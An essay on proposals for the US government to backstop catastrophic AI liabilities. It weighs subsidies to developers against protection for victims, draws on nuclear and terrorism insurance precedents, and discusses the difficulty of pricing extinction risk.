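Some people in the industry want the US government to cover the largest AI liabilities, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. One objection is that a government that pays for disasters encourages companies to risk them. The strength of that effect depends on whom the backstop protects. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has $50 billion of insurance and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. Without a backstop, the insurer pays $50 billion, the developer loses its $100 billion, and the victims bear the other $850 billion. If the government promises to pay everything above $50 billion and asks nothing in return, its expected cost is $950 million a year. Of that, $850 million protects victims and $100 million subsidizes the developer.

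The government could help the victims without giving the developer that $100 million. It could pay them first and then claim whatever the developer has, or it could charge for the cover in advance. Price-Anderson protects operators as well as victims because it caps what operators owe.

Supporters of a backstop argue that taxpayers already carry much of this risk. Governments find it hard to refuse help after a disaster, as *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* also argues, so developers may already expect a rescue they haven't paid for. A programme that charged developers fees would reduce this subsidy. After insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of September 11, 2001, many stopped covering terrorism or severely limited their cover, and the US government had to step in to stabilise the market. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could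 cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew.

The American terrorism programme limits insured payouts to $100 billion a year, and Weil notes that Congress could choose a different limit for AI. Trout would make any AI programme expire unless Congress renewed it, or require developers to take over more of the risk as they became able to.

This argument for a backstop works only if the government charges roughly the right fee. If the true risk were ten times the official estimate, developers would pay a tenth of what they should, and they would have a strong incentive to lobby for the lower estimate. Claims from a series of smaller disasters would eventually show that the fee was too low, but extinction would never produce a claim, so the government's accounts would not reveal the error.
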